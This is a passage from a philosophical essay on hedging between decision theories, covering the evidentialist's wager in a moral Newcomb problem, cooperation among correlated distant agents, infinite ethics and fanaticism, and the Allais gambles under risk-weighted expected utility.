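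The same thought raises a difficulty for the wager. Suppose an altruist has 1% credence in EDT and takes one box purely as a hedge. Her choice is evidence mainly about people who share her doubts and are wondering whether to hedge. It gives her no new evidence about convinced evidentialists, who also take one box but for a different reason, because she already knew what EDT recommends. Nor does it give her any about convinced causal decision theorists, who will take both boxes anyway.

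So she should count only those people among her correlated agents. Suppose that 100,000 others face Moral Newcomb, of whom 68,000 are sure of CDT, 30,000 are sure of EDT and 2,000 are as unsure as she is. At one percentage point each, the 2,000 raise EDT's stakes to 8.8 × 21 = 184.8 lives, which is still above the 99 she needs. Including the 30,000 evidentialists would have raised them to about 2,825.

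The relevant group is smaller, but its members may resemble one another more closely. Two people who have the same credences and apply the same rule to the same numbers will almost certainly reach the same answer. If the altruist's choice were perfectly correlated with theirs, she would need only eleven of them. The wager would be seriously weakened if hardly anyone ever hedged between decision theories. Philosophers have discussed the idea for only a few decades, so it is hard to estimate how many people will eventually adopt it, but eleven, or even a thousand, is a small number to require.

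Oesterheld makes a similar allowance for ignorance in his argument about cooperation between distant agents. He supposes that 99.99% of them have no correlation with us, perhaps because they have never heard the argument. If the remainder includes a billion agents, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more to do so.

Oesterheld explains why this need not be a long shot at an enormous prize. If a box holds a million balls, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if the distant agents choose mostly independently of one another, it is nearly certain that some will be influenced in the evidential sense. If they would instead all switch together or not at all, the same average of one percentage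 point would mean a 99% chance that nothing happens. The credence-weighted rule treats the two cases alike because they have the same expected value. In both cases, the altruist still has only 1% credence in EDT itself, so the wager remains a long shot in that respect.

### Twins who want the opposite

So far, all the correlated agents have wanted to save lives. But the evil twin, who gave his winnings to an anti-charity, reasoned exactly like the altruist and wanted the opposite. If the universe contains many such twins, her one-boxing is also evidence that they one-box and do a great deal of harm.

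An agent can reduce EDT's stakes in another way, by being anti-correlated with the altruist, so that he tends to take both boxes when she takes one. His aims may be the same as hers. For the calculation, the two kinds of agent have the same effect. Let G be the number of agents whose choices add to the good that her one-boxing indicates, and let B be the number whose choices subtract from it. At one percentage point each, EDT favours one-boxing by

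8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × (G − B)) lives

If B exceeds G by exactly 100, EDT is indifferent, so CDT determines the choice even for someone who is almost sure of EDT. If B exceeds G by 1,000, EDT favours taking both boxes by about 79 lives.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that a balance between the two groups would be a "striking coincidence". The formula supports this, since distant agents reduce the size of EDT's stakes below 8.8 lives only if B exceeds G by between 0 and 200, a narrow range when either group may number in the millions. Outside that range, the stakes under EDT are higher than before, in one direction or the other. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if the harmful agents predominate, even a convinced evidentialist should take both boxes. This is consistent with their claim, because she would still be doing what EDT recommends. But the wager would then be rather pointless in Moral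 Newcomb, since CDT also recommends taking both boxes.

But the altruist doesn't know which group is larger. Suppose she is certain that one outnumbers the other by a million, but thinks either is equally likely to be the larger one. Under EDT, one-boxing is better by about 88,009 lives if there are more helpful agents, and worse by about 87,991 if there are more harmful ones. The average is 8.8 lives in favor of one-boxing, the same as if no other agents existed.

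Evidential expected value depends on the agent's own probabilities, so an imbalance between the groups gives her a reason to choose one option over the other only if she expects a particular group to be larger. She can be confident that the groups are not perfectly balanced without having any such expectation. On this point, the objection succeeds against the argument from coincidence.

But if she raises her probability that the helpful agents predominate even slightly, from 50% to 50.1%, she should expect a surplus of 2,000 of them, and EDT's stakes rise to 184.8 lives. At 1% credence in EDT, she should then take one box. If she shifts by the same amount in the other direction, EDT favours taking both boxes by about 167 lives. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is 50% or 50.1%, so she would need a good reason for such a shift before letting it decide whether ten people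 get the cure.

She might investigate which group is larger and act on what she finds, but the research could weaken her correlation with her evil twins. Suppose they carry out the same research. If she learns that agents with her values are the majority, they learn that agents with theirs are the minority. They now have different evidence about their own position and may no longer reason as she does, so her choice is weaker evidence of theirs.

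### Reasons to expect more allies than opponents

The case against widespread anti-correlation is strong. Oesterheld suggests imagining that about 0.1% of the agents who have considered his argument cooperate, and then learning that one randomly chosen agent does. Most people would slightly raise their estimate of that share. Believing in general anti-correlation would require lowering it, which would be bizarre. An agent could reason as we do and then invert the answer, but evolution would be unlikely to favour such a procedure.

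There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated agents' choices can be. Score an agent's choice as 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he doesn't. The covariance of two agents' choices is positive if they tend to match and negative if they tend to differ. Three agents cannot all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. More generally, the variance of the number of cooperators among n agents is the sum of the variances of their choices plus the sum of the covariances between different agents, counting each pair twice. This total cannot be negative, and the variance of each yes-or-no choice is at most 1/4, so the covariances must add up to at least −n/4.

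An average agent's covariances with all the others therefore total no less than −1/4, however many others there are. If the covariances are positive, they can total as much as (n − 1)/4, which is almost 250,000 for a million agents. Oesterheld cautiously concludes that someone unsure of the sign of the correlations can act as if they are mostly positive, because her choice matters so little if they are mostly negative. He admits that the details, and even whether the argument works, depend on the probabilities she assigns to different covariances. The argument also assumes that she is not exceptional, because a single unusual agent could be negatively correlated with everyone else.

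However, none of this applies to evil twins, who make the same choice as the altruist. Their covariance with her is positive, so the limit on negative covariances allows any number of them. A reply to the problem of evil twins has to concern agents' values rather than the covariances between their choices.

One reply is that the agent should think others who reason as she does are slightly more likely to share her values than to have the opposite ones. She knows of one agent who reasons as she does and has her values, namely herself, and of none who reasons as she does and has the opposite values. By ordinary inductive standards, even a single observation should shift her expectations slightly. Evolution also supports the reply, because creatures that evolved to avoid injury and disease probably tend to think suffering is worse than happiness, though evolution may not favour any particular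 taste in wall paint. The argument is weaker for digital minds, which could have whatever goals their makers chose, and Bostrom's highest estimate assumes that most future life is digital.

Different values are also rarely opposite values. An agent who cares only about filling his galaxy with sculpture has no use for a dose of medicine, but he has no reason to spread disease either, so his choices add nothing to G or B. The objection succeeds only if the universe contains roughly as many agents who want people to die as agents who want them to live, and they reason in the same way. Cruelty and extortion could produce some agents who want people to die, but it is hard to see what would produce so many.

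Agents' values may also be connected to how they reason. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, an altruist's evil twins are mostly less correlated with her than her allies are, and should count for less in the calculation.

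These considerations don't establish how large the surplus of allies is, but the wager needs only a small one. With 1% credence in EDT, an expected surplus of 1,026 is enough at one percentage point each. The opposed-twins objection shows that the wager depends on a claim about the values of distant agents, but that claim looks more likely true than false.

### A wager for functional decision theory

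MacAskill and colleagues extend the wager to an altruist who is unsure between CDT and FDT. If the predictor in Moral Newcomb works by modelling the altruist's procedure, FDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 lives, just as EDT does. Each other agent who runs the same procedure adds another 8.8 lives to that advantage. With 1% credence in FDT and 99% in CDT, she should take one box if at least eleven other agents run the procedure.

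An altruist who relies on this wager should expect to find fewer correlated agents under FDT than under EDT, though the ones she finds will count for more. Under EDT, any statistical connection to her choice is enough, but under FDT the other agents must run or model her decision procedure.

The wager also doesn't tell her how to choose between EDT and FDT. Suppose the predictor relies on a bodily trait that accompanies one-boxing, and 999 other agents run the altruist's procedure and face the same problem. On the usual reading, EDT still favours one box, now by 8,800 lives. FDT favours taking both boxes, because the predictions don't depend on the procedure's output, and it does so by 1,000 lives, one for each agent including her. CDT favours both boxes by one life. If her credences are 1% in EDT, 10% in FDT and 89% in CDT, the weighted stakes are

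0.01 × 8,800 = 88 lives for one box

0.10 × 1,000 + 0.89 × 1 = 100.89 lives for both boxes

and she should take both. With 2% in EDT and 88% in CDT, she should take one. Although CDT has most of her credence in either case, its contribution is under one life. In a populous universe, the argument between EDT and FDT can matter far more to a hedging altruist than the argument between EDT and CDT.

### Cooperation with distant agents

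Oesterheld applies the same considerations to agents who want different things. He begins with a version of an experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty participants who reason alike must each send in a letter, C or D, without communicating. Sending C gives $2 to each of the other participants, while sending D gives $5 to the sender. Each participant receives $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. D is still the dominant choice, since it earns the sender $5 more than C whatever the others do. Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for choosing C on the ground that similar reasoners will probably do the same.

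Oesterheld argues that agents in distant parts of a very large universe face a problem like this one. Imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering remains. She can use her resources to produce one more unit of value by her own standards, or to produce 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art and discovery. Somewhere else, an art lover has run out of useful things to do for art but could relieve a lot of suffering with few resources. Neither can reward the other or find out what the other has done. But if they reason alike, one agent's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too.

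In his simplest calculation, n agents choose in perfect correlation. Each can produce u units for her own values, or v units for each of k agents picked at random from the n. If she is generous, all n are, and each has a k/n chance of picking her as a beneficiary. Her expected benefit is

n × (k/n) × v = k × v

so EDT favours generosity when k × v is greater than u. With one beneficiary, v = 100 and u = 1, generosity is better by 99 units. Under CDT it simply costs her one unit, since the others will do whatever they are going to do. The credence-weighted rule therefore favours generosity if her credence in EDT is above 1%.

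The number of agents cancels out of this calculation, so a larger universe does not by itself raise the stakes, although it did in Moral Newcomb. The stakes rise only if more agents share her values. If m agents, including her, share them, then those values gain m × 99 units under EDT when all n agents are generous, while CDT's stakes stay at one unit. In *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, Treutlein (2018) sets out three wagers for taking this kind of cooperation into account when deciding how to act.

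Whom she should benefit depends on the direction of the correlations. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice raises her probability that Bob makes the corresponding choice by 50 percentage points, but she thinks it tells her nothing about Carol's. Bob's choice is similarly informative about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is only evidence that Bob sends money to Carol. If Alice sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. She should therefore benefit Carol, whose choice is evidence about Alice's, even though Alice's own choice tells her nothing about what Carol will do.

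DiGiovanni doubts that cooperation of this kind should guide anyone's actions yet, at least among humans and early AI systems. He thinks agents are mainly correlated with those who share their values, which supports the evidentialist's wager against evil twins but weakens Oesterheld's argument. Suppose 1,000 agents, including the one who wants to reduce suffering, have her values and always choose as she does. Another 1,000 love art, and each is only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to be generous if she is. Each generous act sets back the giver's values by one unit and gives the other side 100. If she is generous, all her allies are too, and their shared aim loses 1,000 units. She can expect one more generous art lover, who contributes 100. EDT then favours keeping the resources by 900 units, and CDT also favours keeping them.

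## The wager in infinite worlds and at tiny credences

The evidentialist's wager depends on there being many agents whose choices are correlated with the altruist's, and an infinite universe would contain them. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives two reasons to take the possibility of an infinite universe seriously. Measurements of the observable universe are consistent with space being flat and infinite, and the theory of eternal inflation implies that infinitely many "pocket universes" form. If every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs in infinitely many places, infinitely many exact duplicates of the altruist face Moral Newcomb, with one dose of a cure in the clear box and ten or none in the opaque one.

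This looks like excellent news for the wager, but it makes the number of lives saved infinite whichever choice they make.

### Ten times infinity

Suppose all the duplicates choose alike and the predictor makes no errors. Each duplicate saves ten people if they all take one box, and one person if they all take both. In standard cardinal arithmetic, two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with nobody left over. To do that here, we can number the people whom one-boxing would save, so that the first duplicate's patients are 1 to 10, the second's are 11 to 20, and so on. We then pair patient 1 with the person the first duplicate would save by taking both boxes, patient 2 with the person the second would save, and so on forever. Both choices save equally many people, so EDT seems to be indifferent between them.

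The same arithmetic threatens CDT, since adding one life to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* says this threatens to paralyze any ethics that adds up value. But the problem may be easier to avoid under CDT than under EDT. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, notes that on the inflationary view we may be able to affect only a finite part of the universe. If so, someone who counts only what she can cause would never have to compare infinite differences, whereas an evidential decision theorist would, because her choice is evidence about places she cannot affect.

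EDT's preference is easy to recover if all the duplicates do the same thing. Suppose the person saved by the single dose would also be among the ten. Then if everyone takes one box, infinitely many people are better off and nobody is worse off. By the Pareto principle, a world is better than another containing the same people if some of them are better off in it and none is worse off. The world where everyone takes one box is therefore better, and we can conclude this without comparing totals.

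However, an infinite universe would also contain predictors who make mistakes and agents whose choices are anti-correlated with the altruist's. Infinitely many people would then be better off if she took one box, and infinitely many others if she took both, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank the resulting worlds.

### Catching Up and Expected Catching Up

MacAskill and colleagues use a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan called Catching Up. It compares worlds using a series of regions, R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, centred on the chooser and growing without limit. One world is better than another if, beyond some point in the series, every region contains more value in the first world than in the second.

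Suppose R₁ contains only the altruist, and each larger region adds one more agent. The nearest three always do the opposite of what she does, and everyone farther away does the same as she does. If she takes one box instead of both, the difference in lives saved within each successive region is

+9, 0, −9, −18, −9, 0, +9, +18, …

From the seventh region onwards one-boxing is always ahead, so it leads to the better world despite the three contrary neighbours. MacAskill and colleagues assume that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every region beyond some size. They think anyone who accepts the corresponding assumption about a finite universe should accept this one too.

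Catching Up ranks worlds, but the altruist must choose between acts whose outcomes are uncertain. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, explains why a ranking isn't enough for this. Someone who knows only that one outcome is best, another is second and a third is worst can't tell whether to take the second for certain or toss a coin between the other two. He would also need to know how much better each outcome is than the next.

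Expected Catching Up, which comes from Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, replaces the value in each region with the expected value. One act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every region beyond some point. Within a finite region all the quantities are finite, so the altruist can use the credence-weighted rule there as usual. If a region contains N duplicates, including her, and the predictors are 99% reliable, EDT favours one-boxing by 8.8 × N lives. CDT favours taking both boxes by one life in every region. With credence c in EDT, one-boxing is therefore ahead when

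c × 8.8 × N > (1 − c) × 1

However small c is, some region contains enough duplicates to satisfy this, and so does every larger region.

The exchange rate between the theories no longer matters either. If V_CDT = k × V_EDT + m for some finite k and m, m cancels when we compare two options, and k only multiplies the 1 on the right-hand side. The table shows how many duplicates a region must contain before one-boxing is the better option.

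| Credence in EDT | A life counts equally under both theories | A life counts a million times as much under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | about 11 million |
| One in a million | 113,637 | about 114 billion |
| 10⁻³⁰ | about 10²⁹ | about 10³⁵ |

An infinite universe contains more duplicates than any of these numbers, so the arguments for a shared value function matter only for the finite wager.

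### Moving the patients

Expected Catching Up depends on where people are, so it conflicts with Pareto. Suppose that as we travel outwards from the altruist, we meet two correlated agents for every anti-correlated one. Correlated agents do what she does, and anti-correlated agents do the opposite. If she takes one box, each group of three saves 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 people. If she takes both, each group saves 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, so one-boxing is better.

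Because there are infinitely many patients of each kind, we can rearrange where they live, without changing anyone's fate, so that we meet the patients of two anti-correlated agents for every correlated one. One-boxing now saves 12 people for every three agents, and taking both boxes saves 21, so Expected Catching Up favours taking both boxes. But each rearranged world contains the same people with the same welfare as the original, so according to Pareto it is exactly as good. The move should therefore have made no difference to which choice is better.

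Rules other than Catching Up share this defect. *Infinite utility* (2021) credits James Cain with showing that a Pareto principle for times conflicts with one for persons. Wilkinson argues in *Infinite aggregation* (2020) that we can say a world is better if every region contains more value, or that it is better if every person has more, but not both. He argues that choosing the principle for persons leads to serious problems, including incomparability.

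Askell chooses persons and accepts that most infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. In one of her arguments, worlds 1 and 2 have different inhabitants, and each contains infinitely many happy and infinitely many miserable people. Suppose world 1 is at least as good as world 2. Imagine a world 3 just like world 1 but with world 2's inhabitants, and a world 4 just like world 2 but with world 1's inhabitants. If it doesn't matter which people play which roles, world 3 must be at least as good as world 4.

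But we can assign the roles so that some of world 2's people are worse off in world 3 and none is better off, while some of world 1's people are better off in world 4 and none is worse off. By Pareto, world 2 is better than world 3, and world 4 is better than world 1. So world 2 is better than world 1, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning shows that world 2 isn't at least as good as world 1 either. Askell extends the result to worlds that share some or all of their inhabitants. To avoid this result, we would have to give up Pareto, the transitivity of "at least as good as", the irrelevance of particular identities, or the assumption that we can reassign people to roles in this way.

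### Hyperreal values

Bostrom proposed a different method, which represents infinite values with hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinite and infinitely small ones. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, develops the idea and writes ω for the number that corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. If each region adds one duplicate, the running totals are 10, 20, 30, …, or 10ω, for one-boxing and 1, 2, 3, …, or ω, for taking both boxes. Both values are infinite, but the first is ten times the second. With the predictors' errors included, EDT's stakes are 8.8ω lives. Multiplying this by any positive real credence still gives an infinite number, so the wager succeeds on this method too.

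Some hyperreal totals depend on an arbitrary choice. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Its hyperreal value is positive if we give priority to the odd positions in this sequence and negative if we give priority to the even ones, and either choice is mathematically valid. If the balance between helpful and harmful agents swings back and forth like this as the regions grow, EDT's recommendation is arbitrary. Ord calls such cases indeterminate. The rankings that don't depend on the choice match those of a close relative of Catching Up, but hyperreals also give us numbers that we can multiply by probabilities.

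The totals also depend on where we start counting, although physical space has no privileged starting point. And they still change if we rearrange the patients. In the example with groups of three, rearranging them changes the total for one-boxing from about 7ω lives to about 4ω, and the total for taking both boxes from 4ω to 7ω.

Wilkinson objects to how Arntzenius and Bostrom handle uncertainty, which is in effect to calculate the expected value at each place and then compare the results. His example is an energy source that brings large but temporary benefits and causes pollution forever. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the pollution does one unit of harm every year. The benefit comes in only one year. It has probability 1/2ⁿ of coming in year n, and if it does, it is worth 2 × 2ⁿ units. The expected benefit is therefore 2 units in every year and the harm is 1, so using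 the energy source has a higher expected value than not using it over any period. But the benefit is finite whichever year it comes, and the harm is endless. Expected Catching Up therefore recommends an act that is certain to lead to a worse world by Catching Up's own standard.

This flaw doesn't arise in the wager, because nobody in it can save more than eleven people, so it doesn't involve ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities. But the flaw makes it harder to justify the wager by appealing to Expected Catching Up as a general principle.

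### The restricted conclusion

Given these problems, MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably endorse a view that supports the wager. They don't claim that the wager succeeds on every acceptable view, or that one must avoid incomparability.

For an altruist who accepts Askell's view, CDT still recommends taking both boxes by the Pareto principle, because doing so saves one more person and makes nobody worse off. Under EDT, she must compare worlds in which infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, and she may be unable to rank them. If so, only CDT makes a recommendation, and the wager no longer gives her a reason to take only one box. It doesn't follow that she should take both, because incomparable options needn't be equally good.

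Her position also requires her to give up a plausible principle. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show in *Share the Sugar* that two such principles conflict if outcomes can be incomparable. Suppose one-boxing gives every patient a better chance of survival, but every world it might lead to is incomparable with every world that taking both boxes might lead to. One-boxing is then better under the first principle, which favours an act that improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. It is not better under the second, which allows an act to be better only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the alternative's.

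Someone who wants to reject Pareto can appeal to Derek Parfit's view of persons. Parfit thought that a person's existence consists only in connected physical and mental events, which makes it more plausible to care about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are. Askell discusses this defence but argues that the alternatives to Pareto are implausible on reflection. I find the rearrangement of the patients hard to dismiss, because if nobody's fate has changed, it is difficult to see why their locations should decide which choice is better.

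### When any credence is enough

If the altruist accepts Expected Catching Up anyway, any nonzero credence in EDT determines what she does. She doesn't need to be confident that the universe is infinite, since a small probability of infinitely many duplicates has the same effect. Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

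This undermines two of the arguments for hedging. In Clear Wish, where the clear box would save a million lives, MacAskill found it obvious that one should take both boxes, because so little was at stake under EDT. If one extra life replaces the stick of gum, EDT favours the opaque box alone by one life, and CDT favours both boxes by a million. With 1% credence in EDT, a lone agent should clearly take both. But if she has more than 99 million duplicates, the credence-weighted rule requires her to leave the clear box behind. MacAskill could reply that his original judgement was about an agent on her own. Still, few people would expect the judgement to reverse when they hear about duplicates in other galaxies.

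The other argument concerned the book from the year 10,000, which seemed well worth $5. Suppose reading it leaves the altruist almost certain that CDT is correct, with a credence of one in a trillion in EDT. She should still take one box, so she had no reason to buy the book. Evidence about which theory is correct is irrelevant to her choice unless it can reduce her credence in EDT to exactly zero.

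The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that one should try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Pascal's reward may not exist, whereas the altruist can be confident that her duplicates and their patients exist. She doubts only whether it should matter that her choice is evidence about them. Her argument therefore depends less on an unlikely story about the world, but it still multiplies a tiny credence by an infinite value.

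Alan Hájek objected that if Pascal's reward has the value +∞, a one in a million chance of taking up the wager is worth as much as taking it up for certain. The objection would also apply to someone who used a lottery to choose between one box and two. Ord answers that with hyperreal values, the one in a million chance is worth only a millionth as much. He acknowledges that this does not avoid fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value is better than a modest value for certain.

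### The price of resisting

One obvious reply is to ignore credences below some threshold, such as one in a million. This doesn't help the many people whose credence in EDT is 1% or 20%, for whom infinite stakes are just as decisive. Like My Favourite Theory, it also makes the answer depend on how we count theories. With a 1% threshold, we would count a 3% credence in EDT but ignore it if it were divided equally among four versions of EDT, since each would get only 0.75%.

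Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes other drawbacks of resisting fanaticism, including having to decline attractive trade-offs. Suppose someone always accepts a 1% relative cut in her probability of winning if the prize becomes ten times as large. After 2,300 such trades, she has less than one chance in ten billion of winning a prize worth 10²³⁰⁰ times the original. To avoid fanaticism, she must refuse one of these trades or deny that a series of improvements makes her better off. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes a related problem. Someone who rejects fanaticism, and whose choices don't depend on the scale of the values, must sometimes prefer a minuscule prize to an astronomically large one that is very slightly less likely.

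She could instead put a ceiling on value, so that no number of saved lives is worth more than a fixed amount. This need not stop the wager. Let the value of saving n lives be n / (n + 1,000), which never reaches 1, and suppose that there are a million duplicates. Ignoring errors, the choice under EDT is between saving ten million lives and saving one million, a difference in value of about 0.0009. Under CDT, it is between a million and a million and one, a difference of about 0.000000001. EDT's stakes are still about 900,000 times higher, and the ratio keeps growing as we add duplicates, because the ceiling also shrinks the value of the one life at stake under CDT.

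Ord also objects that a ceiling changes our values in ordinary finite cases. With the formula above, saving one person is worth about a million times less if a million others have already been saved. How much good someone does today would then depend on how well people fared in the distant past. The usual example is ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends an argument for fanaticism on the grounds that such dependence is absurd.

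Discounting lives by distance is more effective at blocking the wager. If each successive duplicate counts about 9% less than the one before, the infinite series is worth only about eleven duplicates, and an altruist with 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes. But the example assumes she cares about lives wherever they are, and MacAskill and colleagues say theories that discount lives this way are not leading contenders.

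The third reply keeps her values the same but limits how much she hedges. She might count the stakes under one theory as at most a thousand times those under another. A credence in EDT below about 0.1% could then never outweigh CDT. Unfortunately, the limit also applies when there are no duplicates. In Clear Gum, someone with 0.05% credence in EDT would take the gum, even though the weighted value of leaving it is 500 lives. Raising the limit would fix this case, but the problem would return if we put more lives in the opaque box.

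Ord guesses that the solution lies in how demanding morality can be. Perhaps the fanatical option is better, but we are permitted to choose something else. This view is attractive when the better option requires a great sacrifice from the person choosing. In Moral Newcomb, the better option requires no sacrifice from her, because all the doses go to other people.

### Rival wagers

Critics of Pascal's wager often object that other gods might promise infinite rewards for the opposite behaviour. The altruist should similarly ask whether some other decision theory could raise the stakes above EDT's. One candidate is a Contrary Theory, on which she should choose as if everyone else would do the opposite of what she does. With a million others, it favours taking both boxes by about 8.8 million lives. If each of them is correlated with her at one percentage point, EDT favours taking one box by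 only about 88,000 lives. The Contrary Theory therefore outweighs EDT if her credence in it is more than about a hundredth of her credence in EDT.

Nobody has given any reason to believe the Contrary Theory, so its credence should be far lower than that. In a finite world, an invented theory cannot make up for a negligible credence with enormous stakes, because the theories share a value function. A theory that tells the altruist only which probabilities to use cannot have stakes larger than the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. Each agent can save between zero and eleven people, so with a million agents the limit is about 11 million lives. This is 125 times EDT's stakes, so a rival theory needs at least 1/125 of EDT's credence to outweigh it. FDT could meet that condition, but an invention like the Contrary Theory could not.

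In an infinite world, the limit is infinite, so this protection disappears. Suppose the agents correlated with the altruist become rarer with distance, so that only √n of the nearest n are correlated with her, or a million of the nearest trillion. Ord calls the corresponding total a "lesser infinity", of about √ω. EDT still outweighs CDT, because √ω is infinite. But a rival theory that links her choice to a fixed fraction of all agents has stakes proportional to ω, so it outweighs EDT even if she has 99% credence in EDT and one in a trillion in the rival.

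Credences matter again only between theories whose stakes are infinities of the same order. In the earlier bodily-trait case with infinitely many agents, EDT favours taking one box by 8.8ω lives and FDT favours taking both boxes by ω lives. She should take one box if her credence in FDT is less than 8.8 times her credence in EDT. Her credence in CDT makes no difference, even if it is 99%.

The objection therefore damages the infinite wager much more than the finite one. With 1% credence in EDT and a few thousand expected allies, the altruist can defend one-boxing without claiming that every tiny credence matters, and she can dismiss the Contrary Theory as too improbable. Once the number of agents is infinite, she can no longer dismiss a rival theory for being improbable. She must either follow whichever theory links her choice to the most agents, or limit her hedging and accept the problems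 that limit creates.

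## The Allais gambles and risk-weighted theories

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, but most agree that a rational agent maximises expected value. Decision theorists call this view expected utility theory (EU), where an outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. Some philosophers and economists reject EU because it does not allow for caution about the spread of an option's possible outcomes. An agent can be unsure whether EU is correct even when his choice is evidence only about its own effects and CDT and EDT therefore agree.

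### Two pairs of gambles

The economist Maurice Allais published the standard test in 1953. Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets and must make two choices about what the tickets pay. The first choice is between a sure $1 million and a gamble. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
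| First pair: sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First pair: gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second pair: 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second pair: 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the sure million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second. They don't want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have had a million for certain. In the second pair they will probably leave with nothing anyway, so a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize seems worth taking.

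No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Preferring the sure million requires

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.01 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0)

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires

0.10 × u($5m) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m) + 0.89 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) leaves the opposite inequality. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so under EU they can't affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical.

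A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to the common choices in the Allais gambles. One can reject EU, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit EU.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak rejects expected utility theory. She thinks people can have two different reasons to prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Under expected utility theory, both must value the second $50 less than the first.

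The economist Matthew Rabin showed that explaining caution by diminishing marginal utility has absurd consequences. If someone would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich she was, expected utility theory implies that she would also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount at all.

Buchak therefore adds a risk function, r, which determines how much weight a chance of doing better receives. If an option's outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, its risk-weighted expected utility is

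REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%, so bad outcomes matter more than they do under expected utility.

Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p². The gamble in the first pair gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million:

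REU(gamble) = 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

| | EU | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The risk-weighted scores fit the common choices. With this risk function, they do so whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99.

Risk aversion does not change the choice that evidential or causal decision theorists make in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a 99% reliable predictor. If an evidential decision theorist uses r(p) = p² and values each dollar equally, one-boxing is worth $980,100 and two-boxing $1,100, so one-boxing is still better by $979,000. A causal decision theorist with the same risk function still prefers two boxes by $1,000. The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats the scoring of gambles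 as a separate dimension of decision theory, though not a fully independent one.

### Hedging between the two theories

An agent unsure whether EU or REU is correct could apply the credence-weighted rule to these scores. In the first pair, the gamble is better by 0.09 under EU and worse by 0.0099 under REU. With credence c in REU, he should take the sure million when

c × 0.0099 > (1 − c) × 0.09

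that is, when c exceeds about 90%. In the second pair the theories agree. So someone with equal credence in the two theories should gamble both times, and hedging would not explain the common choices. This depends on how much he values the larger prize. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.3, a credence of about 54% in REU is enough to justify the sure million, and both theories still favour the chance of $5 million in the second pair.

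Hedging in this way is equivalent to being mildly risk-averse. The risk-weighted score is a sum in which each term contains r once, so averaging the scores for several risk functions gives the same result as averaging the functions first. An agent with credence c in REU and the rest in EU therefore acts as if he were certain of Buchak's theory and had the risk function

r(p) = c × p² + (1 − c) × p

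With equal credences, both methods give the gamble in the first pair a score of 1.04. If he is also unsure how risk-averse to be, he can include any number of risk functions in the average.

### Different utilities from the same preferences

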